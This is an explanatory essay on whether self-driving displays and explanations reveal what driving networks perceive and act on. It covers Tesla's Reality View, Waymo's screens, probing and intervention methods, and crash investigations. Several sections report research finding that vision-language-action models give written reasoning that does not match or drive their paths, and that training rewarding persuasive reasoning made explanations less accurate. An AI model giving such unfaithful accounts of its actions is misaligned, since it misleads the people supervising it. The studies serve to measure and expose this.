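Musk blames the lag on limited computing power. Reality View has half of one of the three accelerators on the computer's second chip, according to UA.News' *Musk says Tesla cars will not receive AI5 chips*. Musk expects to cut the lag by about 35% by feeding newer features into the picture network while it works. A one-second lag would then fall to 0.65 seconds, and the cyclist would still be about six metres nearer than the screen showed.

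### What a driver can infer from the generated picture

If a cyclist appears in Reality View, the encoder most likely picked up the cyclist and the picture network drew what the features contained. The driving network uses features from the same encoder, so it probably had access to the same information. But it may still have failed to identify the cyclist, and the picture doesn't show whether it did. The cyclist in the picture might also be left over from an earlier picture, or be a detail the picture network generated without support from the features.

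Jalopnik's *Tesla Wants You To Watch Its 'Reality View' Instead Of Paying Attention* (2026) includes a post by someone who concluded from the picture that FSD can see chain-link fences and power lines. The picture is some evidence that the encoder detects fences, but weaker evidence that the driving network does. A network that has learned what streets usually look like could also draw a fence extending beyond the part the cameras captured.

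If the cyclist is missing from the screen, the encoder may have missed the cyclist, perhaps because of glare, in which case the driving network lacks that information too. Or the picture network may have left out someone the driving network registered, or the picture may be late. DonanımHaber's *Tesla, otomobillerinde 1 milyar parametreli yapay zeka modeli çalıştırıyor* warns that the car may have detected an object that never appears on the screen, and concludes that the picture doesn't show how the car perceives its surroundings. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a failure in the shared encoder would affect both networks.

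The strength of this evidence depends on where failures occur. Suppose the driving network fails to register 10 of 1,000 cyclists. In six of these cases the encoder lost the cyclist, so the picture omits the cyclist too. In the other four, the picture shows the cyclist. The picture also omits 30 of the 990 cyclists that the driving network registered. The table compares this invented case with a display that draws exactly the objects on a modular planner's list, assuming the list also omits 10 of the 1,000 cyclists.

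| Display | Cyclists drawn | Drawn but not registered | Cyclists missing | Missing and not registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated picture | 964 | 4 (0.4%) | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Drawing of the planner's list | 990 | 0 (0%) | 10 | 10 (100%) |

Without a screen, the driver knows only that there is a 1% chance the car hasn't registered a given cyclist. Seeing the cyclist in the generated picture lowers this chance to 0.4%, and not seeing the cyclist raises it to 17%. A missing cyclist would be a good reason to take over, even though the car would have registered the cyclist in five out of six such cases. The picture would be much less informative if the encoder caused only one of the ten failures. Seeing the cyclist would then lower the chance only to 0.9%, and not seeing the cyclist would raise it only to about 3%.

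The real figures are not public. In the first days after the release, the evidence consisted of owners' videos and short drives. In Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), the reviewer found the buildings and trees convincing but noticed shifting textures, and could tell from the road signs that the picture was generated. Autotypos' Greek article *Tesla FSD v15* points out that the car produces the picture and the decision separately, so a badly drawn sign doesn't mean FSD misread the speed limit. By the same reasoning, a sharply drawn one doesn't mean FSD read it correctly.

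Tesla could properly test whether the screen shows what the system represents. In his talk, Elluswamy showed a simulator that can alter a recorded drive, for example by making one vehicle cut across the car's path while the others behave as before. Engineers could use it to add or remove a cyclist and check whether the picture and the driving network's output change together.

### What Tesla says the picture is for

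Tesla says that Reality View lets drivers "see & control" what FSD is planning to do, which is a claim about the car's plans, not about what it detects. Arrows mark the street for the planned turn, which helps when two side streets are close together, and a marker shows the selected parking space. Drivers can check these marks against what the car does a few seconds later, so they would soon notice if the marks were often wrong.

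Drivers have limited control over the choice of parking space so far. In *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, Nedelea describes a test drive of about 25 minutes by Sawyer Merritt, who could see the space FSD had picked. Tapping another space did nothing until Merritt switched to manual driving, selected the space and turned FSD back on.

A picture of the whole street can lead drivers to draw conclusions about what the car perceives, whatever its purpose. TechRadar describes the picture's main aim as giving drivers confidence that the car is perceiving the world correctly. Jalopnik objects that an AI-generated image is no replacement for the older data display, and reports that even Tesla owners admit they are confused about which objects the car detects.

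The objection has merit because the older graphics drew separate objects, and each one normally corresponded to a detection by some part of the software. In generated video, a cyclist can look equally real whether or not the car has detected them. However, Jalopnik goes too far in calling the older display the actual data. That display also left out things the car had detected, and in recent years it may have drawn only side outputs of the driving network.

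### A robotaxi's passenger screen

Waymo's passenger screens come closer to showing the list of objects a planner uses, because the software produces explicit objects. The company still edits the display heavily. Powell, who leads Waymo's user experience team, says in *Designing for Trust in Urban Systems with Ryan Powell of Waymo* (2025) that the designers can choose which recognised objects to show.

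The screen once left out traffic cones. Riders grew anxious at roadworks because they couldn't tell whether the car understood the changed layout. The team began drawing the cones, which changed the display but not the car's ability to recognise them. Powell says this small change has been more valuable than perhaps any other feature, and that riders still mention it years later.

The screen also shows things that don't come from the car's sensors. Riders asked why they could see buildings through the window but not on the screen, so the team added dimmed building shapes from Google Maps. A building on the screen is therefore no evidence that the sensors detected it.

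Waymo used to draw other vehicles from lidar points. Lidar reaches only the surfaces that face the car, so the vehicles looked incomplete, and riders wrongly concluded that the system couldn't see well. The team replaced the points with solid shapes, but these hide a real limit, since lidar hasn't measured the far side of a van beside the car.

Pedestrians and cyclists still appear as laser points. Google Design reports that riders like to see their arms and legs moving, and that wheelchairs and crutches also show up. The software must distinguish people from vehicles before it can draw people this way and vehicles as blocks. But the moving limbs are sensor data, and a cyclist's raised arm would look the same on the screen even if the system didn't represent it as a signal to turn.

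The screen also displays short messages, such as "yielding to pedestrians" when a car has stopped for longer than usual (Waymo, 2019). Some newer screens show much less. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) describes a cabin where a lone passenger has full controls on one screen, while the other two may show only a simplified trip status or a media player.

Waymo's edits mostly follow rules for each type of object. A rider who knew that buildings came from a map and that vehicles were always drawn as solid shapes could ignore the decoration and treat the rest as detected objects. Riders have no such rule for Reality View, because one network generates everything from the cyclist to the shopfronts.

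An onboard program in Waymo's cars checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). If the passenger screen draws on the same explicit objects as this program, the program can take into account a cyclist shown on the screen. The screen is less informative about the model that proposes the path, because that model also receives learned vectors.

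## Whether the system acts on what it represents

A screen that shows a cyclist exactly where the software has placed one is evidence about the car's driving only if the car would have driven differently had the software represented the cyclist differently.

### Decodable and used information

Information that someone can decode from a network's internal numbers counts as used only if changing that information alone changes what the network does.

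Researchers look for decodable information with a probe, a small classifier that they train on a network's internal numbers. Write x for the camera images, h for the internal numbers that the network computes from them, and a for the action that it computes from h:

h = f(x), a = g(h)

To find out whether h contains information about cyclists, a researcher would:

1. Freeze the driving network, so that training the probe can't alter it.
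2. Run the network on, say, 10,000 recorded scenes, half of them with a cyclist, and save h for each scene with a label z, which is 1 if there is a cyclist and 0 if there isn't.
3. Train a small classifier q on 8,000 of the scenes to predict z from h.
4. Measure how often q(h) is right on the other 2,000.

If the probe is right 95% of the time and guessing would be right 50% of the time, the information is decodable. The probe has to be small because a large enough network could find the cyclist in the raw images, and its success would show only that the cameras had picked up the cyclist.

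A probe doesn't involve g, so it can't show whether the action depends on the cyclist. Suppose h has two numbers. The first, h₁, is 1 if there is a cyclist and 0 if there isn't, and the second, h₂, is the distance to the car in front, currently 22 metres. One network sets its speed in metres per second as a = 0.5h₂, and another as a = 0.5h₂ − 6h₁. A probe would find the cyclist every time in both networks. With a cyclist ahead, the first network drives at 11 metres per second and the second slows to 5.

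An auxiliary output that supplies the objects drawn on a screen has the same limitation as a probe. Even if training that output has improved f, accurate drawings don't show what g does. This also applies to the separate network that draws Tesla's Reality View.

To learn about g, researchers have to intervene. They change the information and measure how far the action moves, using some distance D between two actions:

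effect = D(g(h with h₁ set to 0), g(h))

In the example, the effect is zero for the first network and 6 metres per second for the second. Real networks usually spread information about a cyclist over many numbers, so researchers find the combination that a probe relies on and erase it. If a simple probe reads the cyclist along a direction w of length 1, then h′ = h − (w·h)w contains nothing along that direction. If the action stays the same, the network may still have used another copy of the information. If the action changes, the cause may be damage from the edit, because h′ can be unlike anything that occurs in normal driving. Erasing a random direction for comparison helps to rule this out.

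Researchers can also erase the cyclist from the camera images and run the whole network again. This comes closer to showing whether the car is responding to the cyclist, which is what a driver wants to know, but it doesn't show whether the response depends on the information behind the drawing. Researchers usually write do(z = 0) to mean that someone has set z to 0 and not merely observed it. In recordings, cars may go slower near cyclists only because cyclists prefer slow streets, whereas p(a | do(z = 0)) describes what the car would do on the same street if someone removed the cyclist.

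### Attention maps

An early test of this kind, reported in Kim and Canny's *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (2017), was of attention maps, which appear to show what a network uses to steer. Kim and Canny used about 16 hours of driving video to train networks that steer from a front camera. An attention mechanism gave each part of the image a weight, which determined how strongly that part fed into the steering. Laid over the image, the weights form a heat map that a driver could easily read.

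Kim and Canny grouped the bright parts of the map into regions, blacked out each one in turn, and measured how much worse the steering became. On two sets of recordings, 62% and 58% of the regions had no real influence. Their explanation is that the attention mechanism has to pick out every place that might matter, such as bushes where road signs often stand, and later layers then discard most of them. A driver who saw the raw map and assumed that every highlighted region affected the steering would therefore be wrong about more than half of them.

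Kim and Canny removed those regions from the map, which makes it much better evidence. It is still imperfect, because a black patch is unusual in a road scene, and blacking out one region at a time can miss information that appears in two places, such as the lane markings on either side. Raw attention maps can also be too blurred to read. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) reports that adding ordinary attention to a driving network called ChauffeurNet produced vague maps that didn't make the network easier to interpret.

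### Causal confusion and the car's own speed

Many driving networks learn by imitation, meaning that engineers train them to copy recorded human driving. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates how this can go wrong with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict the driver's braking very well from the light alone, but it fails on the road because the light comes on only after the car has started to brake. A network that can't see the dashboard has to learn from other cues, such as a pedestrian in the road.

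The brake light is a thought experiment, but the researchers produced the same fault in simple control tasks and three Atari games by adding a record of the player's previous action to the input. In Pong, for example, they printed it as a small number in the corner of the picture. The network with this number predicted the recorded play better than a network without it, but played the game worse.

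Wang and colleagues trained networks to drive in a realistic video game. Two of the networks received an overhead picture of the scene, and one of those also received the car's recent path. That network predicted the recorded driving better, but it drove only about half as far (145 against 269 on the study's distance measure) and had almost twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). So a network may rely on something else even when its input includes a picture that people can read.

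A probe could easily miss this fault, since a network that brakes in response to the dashboard light may still contain decodable information about the pedestrian. An intervention that switches the light on when the road is clear would expose the fault, because the network would brake where a human driver would carry on.

The car's own speed can work like the brake light. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied networks that predict a human driver's path over the next three seconds. Their data came from nuScenes, a widely used set of recordings in which 73.9% of the driving is straight ahead, so continuing as before is usually right. A small network given only the car's own motion and a route command, with no camera images, had an average error of 0.35 metres. VAD and UniAD, two well-known designs that detect objects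 and map the road from camera images, had average errors of 0.37 and 0.46 metres when their planners also received the car's own motion.

The researchers then altered VAD's inputs. Its detection and mapping scores, both out of 100, indicate how good a display of what it perceived would have been.

| Change to the input | Detection score | Mapping score | Average path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 47.0 | 0.37 m |
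| Simulated rain on the images | 29.1 | 13.0 | 0.45 m |
| Blank images | 0 | 0 | 0.46 m |
| Speed halved | 45.5 | 47.0 | 3.19 m |
| Speed set to 100 m/s | 45.5 | 47.0 | 208 m |

When VAD was given blank images, a screen showing its detections would have been useless, but its planned path was only 9 centimetres worse on average. A false speed of 100 metres per second threw the path off by hundreds of metres, though the screen would have been as accurate as usual. In both cases, a driver could have learned little about the path from the screen.

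The cameras made some difference. Without them, the share of paths that crossed the edge of the road rose from 2.5% to 3.7%. Halving the speed is also a weaker test than it looks, since a sensible planner would choose a shorter path for a slower car. And VAD wasn't controlling a car, so its small errors couldn't build up as they would on a road. Still, the planner followed the speed it was given even when that was 100 metres per second, which wasn't consistent with any street in the images.

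Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, found a similar shortcut in newer models that write out their reasoning before planning a path. They built a set of about 50,000 driving examples and trained versions of the models with and without camera images, written reasoning, and a text description of the car's own motion and route. A version with only the text description planned at least as well as the full version. Removing the description lowered planning scores sharply, whereas removing the reasoning changed them little. An extra round of training that rewarded accurate plans and written reasoning didn't fix this.

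Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* that these comparisons involve separately trained models. The comparisons show what a model can learn to manage without, but a model that has images and reasoning might still use them. Researchers have to intervene on that model to find out whether it does.

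### Explanations in words

A sentence such as "slowing for the cyclist ahead" is a display of the same kind as a drawing. The driver can check through the windscreen that there is a cyclist and can feel the car slowing, but can't check that the cyclist is the reason. An explanation is faithful if it gives the cause of the action.

An explanation can be faithful without influencing the steering. If the cyclist caused both the braking and the explanation, the explanation is true even though the car would have braked without generating it. Editing the explanation therefore tests whether the car's path depends on it. To test whether the explanation names a real cause, researchers can remove the cyclist from the images.

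At a minimum, a model's words should depend on the images it is given. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, put driving questions to 12 models that take images and text, first with normal images and then with black ones. On multiple-choice questions about how nearby objects were moving, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 59.0% with normal images and 59.5% with black ones. People scored 93.3% with normal images. The questions stated which camera had filmed the object and where it was in the picture, and the models could often guess the answer from that. Some models depended on the images much more. The largest version of Alibaba's Qwen2-VL fell from 60.0% to 23.5% with black images, below the one in three expected from guessing.

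These models date from 2024 or earlier, are far weaker than today's, and were answering questions rather than driving. The result is mainly a warning about evaluation, because a fluent, plausible answer about a street scene doesn't prove that the model used the camera images.

The most relevant models here, called vision-language-action models, produce both an explanation and a path. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one that writes a short account of what the car should do and why, then computes a path. To check whether the two agree, the developers convert the path into simple manoeuvres, such as "steer left" or "gentle decelerate", and compare these with the text using fixed rules. The score is 1 if both steering and speed match and 0 otherwise.

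After ordinary training, the average score for agreement between the model's reasoning and its path was 0.62. The developers then trained the model further, rewarding reasoning that another AI model judged to be good. The reasoning improved from 3.1 to 4.5 on a five-point scale, but agreement with the path fell to 0.53. The explanations had become more convincing but described the driving less accurately. When the developers also rewarded agreement, it rose to 0.85, and the average path error fell from 2.12 to 1.92 metres.

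Agreement is worth having, but it isn't the same as faithfulness. The part of *Alpamayo-R1* that computes the path receives information from the images and the car's past motion as well as from the text, so it can work out a path without relying on the words. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, make the distinction precise. If the text really determines the action, then overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" should produce a right turn whatever the images show:

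p(path | do(text = "turn right"), images) = p(path | text = "turn right")

A model that computes its path from its written reasoning will always show agreement between the two. But a model can also show perfect agreement if it computes the path in some other way and then generates text to fit. Checking for agreement can therefore rule out some unfaithful explanations but can't confirm a faithful one. The same limit applies to *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026), which also describes rewarding a match between written reasoning and the chosen manoeuvre.

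Foutter and colleagues compared 200 outputs from two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo model, before and after extra training by trial and error. The later version often planned better paths even where its reasoning was unchanged or worse. They then trained a model with a critic that checks each link from scene to description to justification to manoeuvre to path. It scored 4% higher for faithfulness than it did when trained only for agreement between text and path. More persuasively, it responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading existing model to edits in images of rare situations.

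Manalu and colleagues carried out the intervention on the text itself. They took four models, edited each model's explanation, fed it back in, and let the model compute a new path from the same images. Since any change of wording might disturb a path slightly, they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

effect = D(path after edit, original path) − D(path after paraphrase, original path)

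They also blanked the cameras to provide a scale, and counted how often the path ended on the same side, left or right, as the stated move. The table gives the path's average movements for three of the models on the same set of real driving events.

| Model | Stated direction matched path | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 (89%) | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
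| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA's explanations describe its driving well, but its path depends little on their content. Rewriting the decision in the explanation, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", moved the path only a tenth as far as blanking the cameras did, and less than deleting the text did. One possible reason is that AutoVLA also receives a route instruction. An instruction to turn left could produce both a sentence about turning left and a path to the left.

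Alpamayo-1.5 has nearly the opposite pattern. A contradictory sentence can push its path sideways or change its speed, but deleting the sentence has no more effect than paraphrasing it, so the system seems to plan much the same path without the words. Its stated direction also matched the path no more often than a coin toss would. This comparison may understate the agreement, because many of the statements describe small nudges around an obstacle, and the car may be back in line by the end of the path. A bend in the road could also hide a nudge.

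Manalu and colleagues erased from the images an object that the model had given as a reason, such as a stopped truck, in 425 cases across these three models. In every case, the new explanation no longer mentioned it. The explanations evidently depend on the camera images, unlike many of the answers that Xie and colleagues collected from older models. However, the path didn't always change with the explanation. In one example, the explanation switched from nudging right around a truck to nudging left for another vehicle, but the path stayed almost the same.

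*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models what would change if the scene were different, such as if a green light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance. The study also asked the models to plan a path under the changed conditions. Models that answered better didn't plan better paths, and most either overreacted or kept close to their original path. With so few models, the study could have missed a modest link between answers and paths. Even so, a driver shouldn't take a car's correct explanation of why a red light matters as proof that it will stop for one.

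### The case for readable representations

Readable perception can still help a system drive. Li and colleagues built a simple planner with no perception training and no data on the car's own motion, and 4.3% of its paths crossed the edge of the road. When they also trained it to map the road, following the design of UniAD, that share fell to 2.6%. The collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% in turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight roads, perhaps because the map added little there and interfered with planning.

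Training a model to explain its actions can also help. *Alpamayo-R1* left the road in 11% of 75 difficult simulated scenarios, compared with 17% for a version trained only to produce paths.

These results are good evidence that learning to produce a readable output can improve the network as a whole. But they are averages over many scenes and compare one way of training with another, so they don't show whether a network responds to a particular cyclist. To check that, engineers would have to remove the cyclist and see whether the path changes.

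Modular cars give stronger grounds for inferring that the system acts on what it displays, because a planner that receives other road users only as a list of objects can respond to a cyclist only through that list. An engineer can also easily test whether the planner uses the cyclist's entry by deleting it and running the planner again, without damaging anything else.

A cyclist on the list may still have no effect on the path. The planner might have a rule to disregard anything beyond a certain distance, or it might have learned to rely mostly on the car's recent motion, like the network with the overhead picture. It isn't always a fault if an object has no effect. Chembu and colleagues distinguish objects that affect the car now, such as a green light, from those that could soon affect it, such as a pedestrian waiting at a crossing, and those that are irrelevant, such as a van parked out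 of the way. Removing the waiting pedestrian might not change the path even if the car works properly. To learn whether the car responds to pedestrians, engineers have to test it when one steps into the road. A screen that draws all three objects in the same style doesn't show the driver which of them matter.

Some designers of learned systems try to build in a similar dependence. In *NaviDriveVLM* (2026), a large reasoning model guides a smaller, separate driving model, whereas in earlier designs the reasoning mostly served as an extra explanation. Training can still leave the driving model unaffected by this guidance, so this design also needs an intervention test. A stricter design, such as the planner CW-Net, makes the decision pass through concepts that people can read.

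UniAD has one step that certainly uses a readable representation. After the network proposes a path, a separate program moves it away from any space the network has marked as occupied. Li and colleagues found that adding this step reduced collisions with other road users from 0.62% to 0.51%, but raised the share of paths that crossed the edge of the road from 1.7% to 7.8%, because the program used the occupied space but not the location of the road's edge.

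## Whether an accurate picture goes with safe behaviour

A self-driving car can have an accurate picture of the street, respond to every object in it and still drive badly. It may wrongly predict where an object will go, misjudge how much the object matters or choose an unsafe response. It can also drive well when its picture contains many mistakes.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an SUV running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the software had labelled her and where it had expected her to go.

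| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
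| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car was doing about 44 mph (20 metres per second), so it was roughly 110 metres from the point of impact when it first detected her. But every time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and usually treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for a new track to build up, the software predicted that anything labelled a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

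The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could prevent the collision within set limits, not just to make the impact less severe. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

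The operator's tablet showed only the route and the car's movement. If it had also drawn detected objects, it would have shown an object roughly where the pedestrian was for more than five seconds, and an operator who checked only positions would have thought the car was coping. Labels would have been more revealing, because they would have flickered between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, unless the graphics software smoothed out the changes. Predicted paths would have been the most useful, because they would have shown her standing still or moving along the next lane while she was walking towards the car's lane. Even then, the operator would have had only a few seconds to notice, and no picture of the street would have shown the one-second delay.

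### The utility pole in Phoenix

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley drove into a wooden utility pole. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, lists four conditions that together could cause such a collision. The pole had to stand within the road, with no hard road edge on the car's map between it and the driving surface. The perception software had to give the pole a low damage score. The pole also had to be in the car's intended path, with nothing else nearby that the car would avoid.

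The report doesn't define the damage score, but it is presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting the object would do. A car needs something like this to avoid braking for a plastic bag. Even if a screen had shown the pole's position accurately, the car would still have hit it, because the error was in the damage score, which passenger screens don't show.

A passenger could have seen the display draw hundreds of poles correctly and the car pass them safely without discovering the fault either. Most poles stand behind a kerb, and the car would have kept clear of a mapped kerb whatever damage score it gave the pole, so passing them safely didn't show how it would treat a pole standing in the road.

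A later Waymo recall concerned a different kind of mistake, in which cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while its red lights were still flashing (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). A screen that showed the bus, and even a message that the car was stopping for it, would not have warned a passenger that the car would set off too early.

### How often a system can see an obstacle and hit it

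Crash reports don't show how common such failures are. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured a rate for Alpamayo-1.5, the NVIDIA model whose path barely changed when researchers deleted its written reasoning. In a simulator, they put a stationary obstacle in the car's lane, 8 to 30 metres ahead, and built a matching scene without it. A probe told the two scenes apart with a score of 0.998, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet 58% of the model's planned paths ran into the obstacle.

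This is partly a failure of the second premise, because the planned path depended far more on the car's recent speed than on the obstacle. But the obstacle still had some effect. When it was 8 metres away, most of the planned paths slowed almost to a stop, but too late. When the researchers used the obstacle's exact position to guide the path as the model generated it, the share of paths that hit the obstacle fell to 14.5%, so the model could plan a stop.

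On recordings of ordinary driving, only 2.5% of the model's paths ran into a stationary object. Most of these objects were vehicles parked at the kerb, and the car didn't need to brake for them. Human drivers rarely have to brake hard for something standing in their lane, so recordings of human driving contain few such scenes. Someone supervising this model in everyday traffic could see an accurate picture for weeks before meeting the situation in which the model fails.

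### Harmless errors

Many mistakes in the picture have no effect on the driving. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) estimated how hard a car would have to brake or swerve because of each error that three perception systems made on two sets of recordings. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for danger. The share above the thresholds overstates the risk, because the test for a possible collision ignored lanes. On one set, about 90% of the missed cars rated critical weren't in the automated car's path.

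*Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to identify the errors that matter before they happen. The method adds an imaginary object to the scene, reruns the planner and checks whether the chosen action changes. Repeating this across a grid of positions produces a map of where an unseen object would change what the car does. For a simple planner that only brakes, this area is a short corridor in front of the car. When the car is already braking as hard as it can, the area is empty, because another obstacle couldn't make it brake harder.

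The small size of this area helps to explain why a blurred image is often good enough. When Pham and colleagues gave the detector a low-resolution copy of the camera image instead of a sharp one, the planner chose the same action in 79% to 93% of frames, depending on the recordings. Most frames needed no braking, so this is weaker evidence that blurred images are good enough than the percentages suggest.

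A more accurate picture can lead to worse driving. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Pham and Ho, 2026) describes a scene in which a detector missed a bus at low resolution but found it at high resolution. The bus wasn't in the car's path, but the software misjudged its position and braked hard. With one braking program, the sharper images made the decision better or worse in only 273 of 3,376 frames. Across all the planners and recordings tested, 34% to 62% of such changes were for the worse.

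A driver who took over whenever the screen showed a mistake would therefore often intervene needlessly, which is a high false-alarm rate in signal-detection terms.

### Measuring an error by its effect on the plan

Engineers usually score perception by counting missed and invented objects, which can make a missed car in a distant car park as bad as a missed car straight ahead. Planner-centred measures instead weight an error by how much it changes the plan. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a planner on recorded driving to predict where a car will be at each moment over the next four seconds. They then ran it twice on every scene, once with the true objects and once with the objects a detector had found, and added up the differences:

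PKL = Σ D(p(position | true objects), p(position | detected objects))

The sum runs over the future moments. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is calculated by multiplying each probability in the first set by the logarithm of its ratio to the matching probability in the second, then adding the results.

Suppose the only two outcomes are slowing down and keeping speed. When the detector places the cyclist correctly, the planner gives slowing a probability of 0.9. If the detector misses a van in the next street, the probability stays at 0.9 and the error scores 0. If it places the cyclist slightly too close to the kerb, the probability falls to 0.8 and the error scores 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.04. If it misses the cyclist, the probability falls to 0.1 and the error scores about 1.76. An ordinary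 count of missed objects would treat the van and the cyclist as equal.

Philion and colleagues asked people online which of two sets of errors was more dangerous, in scenes where PKL and a standard detection score ranked them differently. The respondents' choices matched PKL's ranking 79% of the time, though some of their comments suggested they hadn't understood the task.

But a big change of plan isn't always dangerous. Li and Yang (2023) point out in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* that a car that makes a long detour around a traffic cone that isn't there changes its plan a lot but does little harm, while a car that shifts slightly to one side and hits a real cone changes its plan very little. They propose measuring how an error changes the planner's preference between actions.

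In one example, a car 2 metres wide is driving down the middle of a road. Hitting a cone scores −10, braking hard scores −5 and driving on safely scores 0. The cone is really 2 to 3 metres left of centre, so driving on is best. If the software places the cone 2 metres too far right, at 0 to 1 metre left of centre, driving on appears to score −10 and the car brakes hard unnecessarily. A larger error of 5 metres, which puts the cone 2 to 3 metres right of centre, is harmless because driving on still appears to score 0 and the plan stays the same.

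The harm from missing an object also depends on what the car could have done about it. Li and Yang simulated a car that needed about 30 metres to stop. Missing a stationary vehicle 30 metres ahead was worse than missing one at 20 metres, because the car would have hit the nearer vehicle even if it had detected it. A person looking at a screen can't do these calculations, and would probably be more alarmed if the nearer vehicle were missing.

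### Visible slips as evidence about the whole system

Harmless errors may still help a driver judge the system overall. It isn't dangerous if a pedestrian on a distant pavement flickers on the display, but the weakness that causes the flicker might also make the car miss someone in the road.

Suppose a good system fails in 1 difficult scene in 10,000 and a bad one in 1 in 500, and a driver doesn't know which of them is in the car. The driver can compare how probable the evidence would be with each system. After n scenes without a failure, the evidence favours the good system by

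(0.9999 / 0.998)ⁿ to 1

Now suppose that the screen also shows visible slips, such as a cyclist who vanishes for a moment, in 1% of the good system's scenes and 5% of the bad one's. Five slips in 100 scenes favour the bad system by

(0.05 / 0.01)⁵ × (0.95 / 0.99)⁹⁵ ≈ 62 to 1

| Evidence | Probability with the good system | Probability with the bad system | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scenes, no failure | 99% | 82% | Good, 1.2 to 1 |
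| 3,000 scenes, no failure | 74% | 0.25% | Good, 300 to 1 |
| 100 scenes, 5 slips | 0.29% | 18% | Bad, 62 to 1 |
| 100 scenes, no slips | 37% | 0.59% | Good, 62 to 1 |

If the driver meets 20 difficult scenes a day, 100 scenes take five days and 3,000 take five months. The best argument for displays is that counting slips can give the driver in days the kind of evidence that failure-free driving takes months to provide, because failures are too rare to count. Even a driver who began by thinking the good system nine times as likely as the bad one should, after five slips, think the bad one about seven times as likely as the good one.

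The argument holds only if systems that show more slips also fail more often. If the bad system fails because of a low damage score or a delay before braking, it may show slips just as rarely as the good one, and counting them won't help tell the two apart. If the good system's screen draws every uncertain detection and the bad system's screen smooths them out, the good system might show slips in 5% of scenes and the bad one in 1%. Five slips would then favour the good system by 62 to 1, but the driver would conclude that the system was the bad one. The calculation also treats slips as independent, but five slips caused by one dirty camera on one wet evening are much weaker evidence than five on different days.

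There is some evidence that systems with more perception errors fail more often. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) put 16 detectors in turn into the same simulated car and compared their accuracy with how often the car crashed. Two ordinary accuracy scores each had a correlation of about 0.9 with the number of collisions, where 1 would be a perfect match. Two simple planner-centred measures, based on how far the planned path moved, did worse, at 0.77 and 0.65. This may be because ordinary scores count every error, including harmless ones, and so use more evidence about the detector's general quality.

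But every car in that experiment had the same planner and got the location of its lane and the state of the traffic lights from the simulator, so perception was almost the only thing that could make one car safer than another. Cars on sale also differ in their planners and their graphics. Eight of the 16 detectors were only half trained, so the range of quality was probably wide. Pham and Ho tested a smaller difference by running the same detector at two resolutions. Across 850 scenes, the sharper images didn't reliably improve braking. Slips may be a good way to spot a poor system but much less useful for choosing between two fairly good ones.

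### Track records

The main alternative to judging a system by its picture is to judge it by its driving record. If failures are independent and a system has driven n miles without one, a person can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n per mile. The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), since a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of driving that far without a failure.

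In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far a self-driving fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was at least as safe as American drivers. Those drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, so the fleet would need about 275 million miles. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving around the clock at 25 mph.

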